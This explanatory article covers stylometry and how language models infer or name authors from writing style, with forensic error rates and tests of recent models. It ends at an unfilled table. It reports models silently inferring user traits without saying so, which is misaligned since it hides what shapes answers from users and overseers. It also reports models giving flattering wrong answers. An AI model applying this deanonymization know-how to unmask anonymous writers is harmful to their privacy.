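# How language models infer who their users are from writing style

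## What does it mean for a model to infer who is writing?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model can often use clues in a person's messages to infer things the person never stated, such as their first language or level of education, and occasionally their name. Long before chatbots existed, scholars measured writing style, first by hand and later by computer, usually to find out who wrote a text. They call this stylometry.

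Take this message, invented for illustration:

> Hiya, I've analysed three seasons of nest data from colour-ringed curlews and my supervisor wants random slopes in the model. I am not understanding what is the difference with random intercepts. Viva is in a fortnight so a short answer please, cheers!

The writer gives no name, age or country, but *analysed* and *colour* are British spellings, *hiya*, *fortnight* and *cheers* are British idiom, and a *viva* is the oral examination at the end of a British doctorate. The second sentence contains constructions that few people raised in Britain would write, so English may be the writer's second language. That guess would be wrong if the writer grew up with Indian English, in which "I am not understanding" is common. The topic narrows the possibilities further, because few people write a thesis on curlew nests and even fewer have an examination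 on one within two weeks.

### Four tasks

In authorship attribution, the analyst names the writer. For example, the analyst might use earlier emails from the eight doctoral students in one bird-research group to work out which of them sent a message. In authorship verification, the analyst decides only whether the same person wrote two texts, as when a supervisor compares the message with one student's thesis draft. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats these two as the core tasks, to which researchers can reduce others, such as finding where the style changes in a document.

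Author profiling estimates a writer's traits rather than naming the writer. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) gives age and gender as examples. A profile of the curlew writer might describe a doctoral student and ecologist who lives in Britain and is probably not a native speaker.

Deanonymization means connecting an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person, or to that person's other accounts. If the student also posts under a pseudonym on a birdwatching forum, linking the forum account to the message would count, and so would linking either of them to a page on a university website. The term covers any method, including those that don't use style. Someone with a list of upcoming vivas could identify the student from the topic alone. Profiling can also lead to deanonymization, since each correctly inferred trait reduces the number of people who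 could have written the text.

### Style cues and content cues

Style cues come from how a person writes, including function words such as *the* and *of*, punctuation and spelling, while content cues come from the topics, facts and cited works in the text. In the example, *cheers* is a style cue and the mention of curlews is a content cue. *Ringed* is harder to classify because it points to both a topic and a dialect. Hardly anyone needs the word except to write about birds, and Americans writing about birds would mostly use *banded*.

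Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, argues that researchers should not assume any feature of style to be independent of topic. If a writer's known texts are all about theatre, they will contain the letter pair *th* unusually often, and a classifier that counts letter pairs will tend to attribute other people's texts about theatre, or about theory, to that writer. Function words can also vary with topic. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek newspaper writers who both covered culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic, and the writer whose sentences were longer on one subject had the shorter sentences on the other. Mikros and Argiri then kept only 22 measures that seemed independent of topic. With these, a classifier could no longer tell culture from politics (49% correct, down from 79.5%), but it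 still told the writers apart 93% of the time, down from 96%. The remaining measures therefore carried information about authorship apart from topic, at least in the easy case of two candidates.

Genre causes a similar problem for profiling. Herring and Paolillo, whose work Wang also covers, found that diary entries on weblogs tend to use the first person, while entries commenting on outside material tend to use the third. This difference explained patterns that a reader might have attributed to the writers' gender.

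A model can also appear to recognise an author's style when it is actually recognising the topic, because people return to their favourite subjects. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained models to decide whether two Reddit texts shared an author. One model, trained with no control for topic, scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when the texts by different authors could come from anywhere in the data. When those texts came from the same conversation, and so mostly concerned the same subject, its score fell to 0.58. The model seems to have relied mostly on topic.

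Today's models use both sorts of cue together. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who wrote them. The model correctly named the author of one signed review in a scientific journal. Its stated reasons resemble the reading of the curlew message above: the reviewer's description of themselves as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how economic growth relates to happiness, British spelling, and faintly non-native syntax. By the model's account, the topic narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing eliminated most of those. This account may not match the computation that produced the name.

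Desai and colleagues also measured how often a model could identify a paper's author from its topic alone. They took 34 new papers on language technology and asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked directly for the author, it named one for 76%. Part of the rise from 12% to 76% comes from content rather than style, because a full paper has much more detailed content than five keywords do, including the works it cites.

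### Closed sets and the open world

In a closed-set problem, the analyst has a list of candidates that is certain to include the true author. In an open-world problem, the analyst has no list. Many real cases fall between the two, because the analyst has a list but the true author may not be on it. A sound method must then allow "none of these" as a result. The eight students in the bird-research group form a closed set only if nobody outside the group could have sent the message.

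Identifying an author gets harder as the list of candidates grows. Wang cites one method whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000. But even a long list can help. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 2,000 anonymous reviews written for the 2020 meeting of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The model named the right reviewer 55% of the time with no list and 76% of the time when the prompt included the 3,672 reviewer names that the conference had published. The prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author was on the list. For about 16% of the reviews the author wasn't, because reviewers could opt out of having their names published. The model could not identify those authors if it followed the instruction.

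### Why next-word prediction rewards guessing the writer

Nobody has to program a language model to study writers. During training the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Different people continue the same sentence differently. Someone who has just written *analysed* with an *s* will probably spell *colour* with a *u*, so a model that can tell roughly what kind of person is writing makes better predictions. In symbols, with the sum running over kinds of writer:

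P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

The last factor is a guess about the writer. Training scores this guess only indirectly, by scoring the prediction, which a better guess improves.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia that has three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling the author's type, and trained a small neural network to predict how each article continued. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the fifth token (the unit of text a model processes), identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

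That is close to the best possible result, assuming each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size with no overlap. A type-O author will draw five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, and those articles are indistinguishable from a type-A or type-B author's. Since a third of the authors are type O, even a perfect reader would misclassify about 2% of articles. Real prose is far messier, and Andreas says only that language models *sometimes* form approximate, partial representations of the person behind a text.

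Experiments with real books show the same link between prediction and authorship. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small, old model, on each author's works. Each copy predicted unseen text by the author it was trained on better than text by the others. The method also confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. Baum and Thompson both wrote about Oz, so a difference in subject can hardly explain that result.

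Training text often includes names as well. *The Pile* (2021), a large public collection of training text, lists the author at the top of every document from the technology forum Hacker News and includes the username with each comment. Another part of the collection omits the tags that marked each speaker but keeps the speaker's name. Documents like these pair a name with a sample of that person's prose, thousands of times for someone who posts every day.

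### Memory, account details and recall

A chatbot can have information about its user without inferring anything from their writing. Many products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. If a user mentioned a name in March and the chatbot uses it in May, the software has stored the name and looked it up.

Account details are easier to overlook. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context, the text it processes before answering. A model working on someone's computer may also find their name in settings or personal files. These details can spoil an experiment. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The researchers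 therefore ran nearly all their tests through a programming interface (API) that passes no account information to the model.

A model can also identify an author by recall. If it names the author of a famous speech, it may have seen that speech in training with the name attached. To rule this out, Desai and colleagues used 15,136 ICML reviews whose text and authorship had never been public, together with texts published after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 still named the reviewer in 55% of cases. Training still matters here, because the model has learned from the person's other writing. Testing what a chatbot can infer from prose alone therefore means ruling out saved memory, account details and recall, the last by using a text that has never been online.

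### Silent inference

An inference is silent when nobody asked for it and the model does not report it. For example, a chatbot might answer the curlew question in short, plain sentences because the message looked like it was written by someone learning English, without telling the student why.

Most attribution experiments ask the model outright for a name, so they show what it can infer on request. That may differ from what it infers while doing another task, such as explaining random slopes. There is also evidence that models make inferences about users without being asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, apparently because it had guessed the user's first language wrongly. Zhong and colleagues gave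 two Claude models the identities of various users and found that the models' behaviour shifted for some of them, but the written reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. The identities came from account details and memory files, so the result shows how seldom the models report such information but doesn't measure how well they infer it from style.

### Measures of accuracy

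Suppose a tool examines messages from 200 people, all of whom it could in principle identify. It names 50 of them and is right about 40. Precision is the share of its identifications that are correct, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of identifiable people it correctly identifies, which is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

A tool can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall. On recent public texts, Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time on the quarter of its answers in which it stated a confidence of at least 25%. Acting only on those answers would give a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22%. Low overall accuracy therefore does little to protect the writers whom the model does recognise.

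The false positive rate is the share of non-matching cases that a method wrongly declares a match. If a method wrongly matches 10 of 1,000 pairs of texts by different people, its false positive rate is 1%. The measure also applies to other yes-or-no questions. When Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon whether a person or an AI had written each text, it labelled one of 9,687 human documents as AI prose, a rate of 0.01%.

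The base rate is how common a true match or trait is before anyone examines the text. If one of 500 students sent a message and nothing else is known, the base rate for each student is 0.2%. When true matches are this rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false matches than true ones. This is one reason forensic examiners often prefer a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did.

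Base rates matter just as much in profiling. In *Language Models Model Us*, an online article from 2024, the older model GPT-3.5 guessed the sexual orientation of dating-site users from their essays and was right 67% of the time. But 93% of the users belonged to the same category, so a program that ignored the essays and always guessed that category would have been right more often.

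## How accurate is forensic stylometry, and how often is it wrong?

Forensic stylometry uses writing style as evidence of who wrote a disputed text, such as a threatening letter, a will or a thesis that may have been ghostwritten. Researchers have tested its methods for decades on texts whose authors they already know, and the measured error rates can serve as a comparison for language models. These rates depend heavily on the kind of text. When given pairs of texts by different people, one current method wrongly matched about one in 22 pairs of chat logs and about one in four pairs of news articles.

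### Counting, standardising and measuring distance

An analyst starts with the disputed text and samples of each candidate's writing, then counts features that people seldom choose deliberately, traditionally function words. Juola (2013), in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, gives the example of a salad fork, which may lie *to*, *on* or *at* the left of the plate. The meaning is the same, but each person tends to stick to one preposition.

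Analysts also count character sequences, which are runs of three or four letters and spaces, such as "n th" in *in the*. Even a short text contains many of them, but they can reflect its topic as well as its writer. For example, "thea" appears often in texts about theatre.

Raw counts are hard to compare, because a very common word varies by far more than a rarer one. Analysts therefore standardise each count. They subtract the word's average frequency in a collection of comparable texts and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the word's frequency usually varies. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows built a simple measure of distance on this idea, now known as Burrows's Delta:

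z(word, text) = (frequency in the text − average frequency) / standard deviation

Δ(disputed text, candidate) = the average, over all the words, of |z(word, disputed text) − z(word, candidate)|

A smaller Delta means a closer match. Suppose an analyst uses only three words and has two candidates, Ann and Ben. These invented figures are frequencies per 1,000 words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Ann | Ben |
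|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 | 50 | 66 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 28 | 29 | 27 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |

The standardised values, in the same order of words, are 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5 for the disputed text, −1.0, −0.2 and 1.0 for Ann, and 0.6, −0.6 and −1.0 for Ben. So:

Δ(Ann) = (1.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73

Δ(Ben) = (0.1 + 0.2 + 2.5) / 3 = 0.93

Ann is the closer match under Delta, although Ben's raw word frequencies are closer to those of the disputed text. His differences add up to 4.5, against 16.5 for Ann. Nearly all of Ann's total comes from *the*, a word whose frequency varies a lot from text to text, whereas Ben's 2.5 fewer uses of *but* are much more unusual. With only three words, one of them can decide the result, so real analyses use a hundred or more.

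Delta only ranks candidates, so one of them will always be nearest, even if none of them wrote the text. A distance of 0.73 means little until the analyst knows the usual distance between two texts by the same person and between two texts by different people.

### The Federalist Papers and Robert Galbraith

The *Federalist Papers* are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to support the new US Constitution. Historians long disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how the two men used common words, about thirty of them by Juola's count in Scientific American. According to Juola, Hamilton never used *whilst*, Madison never used *while*, and Madison used *by* twice as often as Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace calculated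 how strongly each word favoured one man over the other, combined the results into odds, and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

The conditions were close to ideal because there were only two serious candidates, and both had left plenty of signed writing on the same subject, in the same form and for the same readers.

Juola had a harder case in 2013. An anonymous tip on Twitter had told the *Sunday Times* that J.K. Rowling was the real author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper asked Juola to compare the book with one novel each by Rowling, Val McDermid, P.D. James and Ruth Rendell. Juola cut it into 11 sections and, using four different features, found the nearest candidate for each section:

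| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-character sequences | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling was nearest in 22 of the 44 comparisons. Juola relied instead on consistency, because only Rowling came first or second on every feature. An author picked at random has an even chance of landing in the top half of four candidates, so the chance of doing so in all four tests is one in 16. Juola admits to "handwaving" the assumption that the tests are independent. They all use the same two books, so the true chance is probably higher. Even at one in 16, about ten out of 160 crime novelists would pass by luck.

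The analysis was convincing because the tip had already singled out Rowling. Juola wrote that the result was suggestive at best, and that someone else might write like Rowling. Peter Millican of Oxford University ran a separate test with different software, then asked for a second book by each author. According to Ben Zimmer's *Little Words Help Crack the Cuckoo's Calling Case*, the two nearest books were both Rowling's, and the second was a Harry Potter novel. Rowling settled the matter when she confirmed that she was the author, less than a day after the newspaper asked her agent.

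### A hundred thousand candidates

Few investigators can narrow the candidates to four people. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs, while earlier work based purely on style had covered about 300 authors. The researchers removed a few posts, usually three, from a blog and had a program identify the blog they came from. The program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of each function word and of words in capitals. The researchers left out features that would reveal the topic.

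In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan reports that the program's first guess was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000. The true author was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. With 40 to 50 known posts by an author, instead of the average of 20, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%. When the program answered only when its confidence was high, over 80% of its answers were right, and it still identified about 10% of all authors.

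A harder test used about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person. The researchers removed one blog from a pair and searched for the other among the remaining 99,999. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Answering only when confident again lost half the correct identifications and raised precision to just over 50%, so almost half the confident answers were still wrong.

Both tests used a closed set, meaning the true author was always among the candidates. In real use, many anonymous writers have no public blog, and any name the program gives for one of them is wrong. Precision would therefore be lower, unless the program's confidence also dropped for such writers. However, Narayanan points out that a determined investigator could check the top 20 names by hand against topic, location or login times, so stylometry can be useful even when its first guess is wrong, if it narrows 100,000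 people to 20.

### When the topic or genre changes

*Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) found a similar loss of accuracy when the known and disputed texts came from different platforms. The fullest evidence on this problem comes from PAN, a workshop series that has run competitions in text forensics since 2007. In its verification tasks, each system receives pairs of texts and estimates, for each pair, the probability that the same person wrote both.

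The 2020 and 2021 editions used fan fiction, and the best systems did well even when the two stories drew on different fictional worlds. The 2020 scores were high partly because the training data included the test authors. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021) split the same data so that the test authors were new, and scores dropped considerably. The 2021 competition also used new authors, but scores were still fairly high, so familiarity with the authors can't fully explain the high scores.

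The organisers then changed the genres used in the test. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 10,478 pairs of texts by 56 young native speakers of English. Each pair combined two different kinds of writing, chosen from essays, emails, text messages and business memos. The best of the seven entries scored 0.598, while guessing would score 0.5.

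A simple baseline that compared four-character sequences ranked first overall, but this reflects the scoring more than any ability to recognise writers. The baseline labelled 9,199 pairs as having the same author and only 17 as having different authors, and left the rest unanswered. Half the pairs shared an author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score about 0.67 on one of the five measures in the ranking. The baseline scored 0.669 on that measure.

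The best entry's results suggest that genre mattered at least as much as text length, which the organisers regard as crucial. The essays were about 17 times as long as the text message samples, yet the entry scored 0.545 when comparing essays with business memos and 0.613 when comparing emails with text messages. The essay and memo score is rough because it comes from only 186 pairs.

The following year's test, reported in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023), compared written texts (essays and emails) with spoken ones (interviews and transcribed speech). Eleven teams entered, most of them using BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The organisers called the results "quite low", and a simple comparison of character sequences was again competitive. The five tasks listed in *Overview of PAN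 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) include watermarking and detecting AI-generated text, but no longer include deciding whether one person wrote two texts.

### Error rates for different kinds of text

*Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) tested LambdaG, a method designed for forensic use, on twelve collections of English texts. LambdaG first hides the topic by replacing content words with their part of speech, so that *the cow jumped over the moon* becomes *the N V over the N*. It then builds a small statistical model of the candidate author's grammar, and others from random samples of many people's sentences. If the candidate's model predicts the disputed text better than the others do, that is evidence that the candidate wrote it, as in the GPT-2 experiment by Stropkay, Chen and colleagues.

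Half the pairs in each collection shared an author. These are the results for six of the collections:

| Texts | Different authors, wrongly matched | Same author, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 7 of 156 (4%) | 7 of 156 (4%) |
| Work emails | 3 of 48 (6%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Amazon reviews | 97 of 1,200 (8%) | 93 of 1,200 (8%) |
| Academic papers | 26 of 140 (19%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
| TripAdvisor reviews | 55 of 240 (23%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
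| News articles | 322 of 1,331 (24%) | 463 of 1,331 (35%) |

Across the twelve collections, the false positive rate ranged from 4% to 25%. Formality probably explains some of the variation, since journalists and academics have less freedom in how they write than people chatting online. It can't explain the gap between Amazon and TripAdvisor, since both are collections of reviews. An examiner who had tested LambdaG only on Amazon reviews would expect about a third as many false matches as it makes on TripAdvisor.

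Methods that can use topic may look more accurate than they are. Nini and colleagues also tested LUAR, a neural network, on the original texts with nothing hidden. On news articles, LUAR was right 81% of the time and LambdaG 71%. On a collection of forum posts in which the same author wrote about different topics and different authors wrote about the same topic, LambdaG was right 87% of the time and LUAR 61%.

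Many methods also need a reference collection, which shows how people other than the suspect write, and an unsuitable collection can make the result much less accurate. Nini and colleagues cite Oren Halvani's tests of the Impostors Method, an established technique, on chat logs. It was right 92% of the time when the reference texts were also chat logs, 74% with blogs, and 54% with business emails or academic articles. LambdaG was less affected, but its accuracy on chat logs still fell by 0.27 when the reference texts were academic papers.

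### What a match is worth

Suppose a tool catches 95% of true matches and has a false positive rate of 1%, lower than LambdaG's on any of the twelve collections. An investigator runs it on the writing of 10,000 people, exactly one of whom wrote the disputed text. The tool will probably flag the author. It will also flag about 1% of the other 9,999, or roughly 100 innocent people. The probability that any one flagged person is the author is:

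0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094, or 0.94%

The same calculation is often easier with odds. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, give the rule that forensic scientists use:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The test reports a match for 95% of texts the person wrote and 1% of texts someone else wrote, so the likelihood ratio is 95. Before the test, the odds that a particular person is the author are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105, which is again a probability of 0.94%.

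The 1% is the chance that the tool would match an innocent person. A juror may mistake it for the chance that this matched person is innocent, which here is over 99%. Lawyers and statisticians call this error the prosecutor's fallacy.

With LambdaG's error rates on chat logs, the likelihood ratio is about 21. A search of 10,000 people would flag around 450 innocent ones, and a flagged person would have a 0.2% chance of being the author.

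The same match can be strong evidence when there are few suspects. If only ten people had access to the account that sent a threat, the odds that any one of them wrote it start at 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 95 raises those odds to about 10.6 to 1, a probability of 91%. To reach 99% from style alone among 10,000 people, the ratio would have to be about 990,000.

### Whether the likelihood ratio is right

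These calculations assume that the likelihood ratio is correct, and most software doesn't produce a correct one directly. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) compare the problem to weather forecasting. If it rains on only 60% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are badly calibrated, even if they usually give wet days a higher chance of rain than dry days.

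Likelihood ratios are usually reported as logarithms, so a value of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect wrote the text as if someone else did. Many of LambdaG's raw scores were between 50 and 100, and one reached 3,321.84. Barlow and colleagues think repetition is the main cause of these high scores. LambdaG adds up the evidence from every word as if each were independent, but someone who has used a phrase once is likely to use it again, so the second use is weaker evidence. An imitator can exploit this. Jamie Starbuck had noticed that his wife Debbie often used semicolons, and when he wrote messages in her name, he used even more of them than she did. LambdaG would count each one as new evidence that Debbie was the writer.

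The usual remedy is to run the method on many pairs of texts with known authors and fit a formula that shifts and rescales the scores. Examiners then check the result with a measure called Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio the method gives a pair. A method that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, has a Cllr of 1. A perfect method scores 0, and a score above 1 means the ratios are misleading on average. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 inside the brackets for a pair that shares an author, but 6.7 for a pair that doesn't.

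Nini and colleagues found that LambdaG's raw scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve collections, including 18 on academic papers. Calibration lowered it to 0.25 on chat logs and 0.30 on Amazon reviews, but only to 0.81 on news articles and 0.89 on academic papers, where the evidence stayed weak. Calibration corrects exaggerated scores, but it can't add information that the text lacks. Ghatpande and colleagues reached a Cllr of 0.325 on Japanese blog posts of about 1,000 characters by 2,287 authors. Their best system combined traditional features, such as where writers put commas, with measurements from language models.

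Short texts give weaker results. Barlow and colleagues tested samples of different lengths, measured in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). With about 100 tokens of each person's known text messages, every version of the method had a Cllr above 0.9, which is close to useless. Results began to improve at about 200 tokens. On work emails, with several thousand tokens per person, the Cllr sometimes fell below 0.005, which is nearly perfect.

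That email result comes from a test with 20 authors, which gave only 20 different-author pairs for each combination of lengths. A method that makes no mistakes on 20 pairs could still have a false positive rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, so the test can't establish a 1% error rate. On the same emails, standard calibration produced a Cllr above 1 at some lengths, probably because it was trained on only 40 pairs.

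### What courts and forensic bodies ask for

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its known or potential error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the expert must also have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case, so a low error rate on Amazon reviews would not by itself satisfy the rule in a case about a ransom note.

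Ghatpande and colleagues list the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales among the supporters of using likelihood ratios to report forensic findings. On this view, an expert may say how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. The expert should not say that the suspect wrote it, because that conclusion also depends on the other evidence, which the judge or jury must weigh.

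Experts agree less about how to arrive at the number. The texts used for calibration should resemble those in the case, but Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has defined how similar they must be, or in what respects. Genuine threats are scarce, for example, so an expert may have to choose between a few real ones and a large collection of angry emails, and an opposing expert can challenge either choice.

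Experts also disagree about how to build the different-author pairs. One might pair the disputed text with writing by random other people, another might pair the suspect's known writing with writing by those people, and a third might leave out the case texts altogether. These choices lead to systematically different likelihood ratios, and there is little research on which is best for authorship. Experts don't agree either on how low Cllr should be before a court relies on the method.

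Barlow and colleagues propose dropping the separate calibration step, which would avoid some of these arguments. Their preferred method multiplies LambdaG's raw score by the share of words in the masked text that appear only once, which lowers the scores of repetitive texts. It did at least as well as standard calibration in about 45% of tests across 15 collections. They can't yet prove why it works and still expect examiners to validate it for every case.

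Nini and colleagues argue that a person's grammar is a "behavioral biometric", comparable to gait or handwriting. The chat log results fit that description reasonably well. The news results fit it less well, since a court would hesitate to rely on a biometric that wrongly found a match in a quarter of comparisons between different people.

Any stylometric method should have a known error rate, measured on texts like the one in dispute. The test texts should be the same kind of writing, of similar length and by comparable people, and some cases should leave the true author out of the candidates. The message about curlews that a student might send to a chatbot is 42 words long, less than half the length of the shortest samples that Barlow and colleagues tested, so even their results give no error rate for it.

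## Can a model name the author of a single text?

The best models can often name the author of a single text if that person has published a lot online, even without a list of candidates or a web search. They usually fail with everyone else. The ability drew wide attention in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised her unpublished writing.

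### Piper's test and attempts to repeat it

Piper gave the model 125 words from a draft column about watching another country's political television. The excerpt was about three times as long as the message about curlews. Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reproduces her post of 17 April, the day after Opus 4.7 was released, in which she called the test one of her secret benchmarks and wrote that models "generally give flattering wrong answers".

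A political column is an easy case, because few people write them and Piper has published many. She therefore tried other kinds of writing. Opus 4.7 also named her from a progress report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review (a genre she had never published in), and the college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her. ChatGPT also named her from the review and the essay. Piper concedes that the essay's subject, a school debating contest, may have given her away.

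Piper then tried passages by friends who publish little or nothing under their own names. The model never named the right person, but it sometimes named someone else in the same circle of friends, including Piper herself.

Other writers soon repeated the test on themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages of her writing to see how little it needed to identify her. The model needed 1,441 words of one old piece, 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details.

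McArdle and Piper are well-known journalists, but Patrick Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Opus 4.7 two paragraphs on reversing positions with an opponent in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online, and it reliably named him. His prompt also included a paragraph he had written about the experiment, which gave the model another sample of his style, but the model never identified him from that paragraph alone.

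Others had less success. Justis Mills has written online under his own name for over ten years. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, he reports that Claude couldn't name him even when he pasted in a whole published post and accidentally included the title of his blog. The ability to recognise people from their prose is nicknamed *truesight*. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the model correctly named a Finnish writer from some texts. From others, it seemed to recognise only that the writer was Finnish, and guessed one of two other people.

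Stevens could not repeat his result with the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Doesn't Know Who You Are*, he reports that it refused far more often and never named him when it did guess. Opus 4.7's success rate had also changed over time and differed greatly between the people who tried his prompt. Another writer commented that Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess, and then left him out of its first 20 names. Opus 4.7 named him from the same prompt without persuasion.

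These reports establish that the model could name some people from a single text, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because people are more likely to write about a correct guess than a wrong one.

### Three rival explanations

Piper had turned off the memory feature and used the private "incognito" mode, which makes it less likely that the model identified her from account details. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and so did Piper through the API, which adds no account information. Account details did affect the guesses for one of her readers, whose saved preferences listed writers he liked. The model kept guessing people from that list until he deleted the preferences, and then it repeatedly named Piper.

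Another explanation is that models tend to guess a few well-known names. Mills argues that a model assigns any text from a given niche to the best-known writer in that niche, and that Piper is the best-known writer in hers. This would explain why the model named her as the author of a friend's messages. Older models did show this tendency. When Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, gave ten of them an unpublished post, two answered correctly and five answered "Scott Alexander". A model that often guesses Alexander would often be right when he tested it on his own writing, even if it could not recognise his style.

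A second reader of Piper's article suggested that the model had learned who tends to ask chatbots to identify authors. Few people do this, and Piper had done it for years. If her earlier tests were in the training data, a request to name an author would itself make her a likelier answer, and a slight resemblance to her prose could then be enough for the model to name her.

A test on one person can't distinguish these explanations from real recognition. Doing so requires texts by many authors, most of whom aren't known for testing chatbots. Someone other than the author needs to submit each text, using an account that contains no clues to the author's identity.

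### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026. They gave each model one text at a time, without tools or web access, and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. They told the model to give its best answer even when unsure. They sent nearly all requests through the API, where the models rarely declined to answer.

The texts came from six sources, two of them private. The private sources were the 15,136 ICML reviews, by 3,342 people, and 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access to the ICML reviews because he had been a programme chair of that conference. He ran the tests on them alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews.

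The other four sources were public but recent: reviews from 47 journals that publish them, research papers on language technology, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All appeared after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so that model can't have trained on them. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its main training data ends in June. The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names, email addresses and similar identifying details, but kept authors' citations of their own work.

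These are the percentages of texts for which each model named the right author:

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
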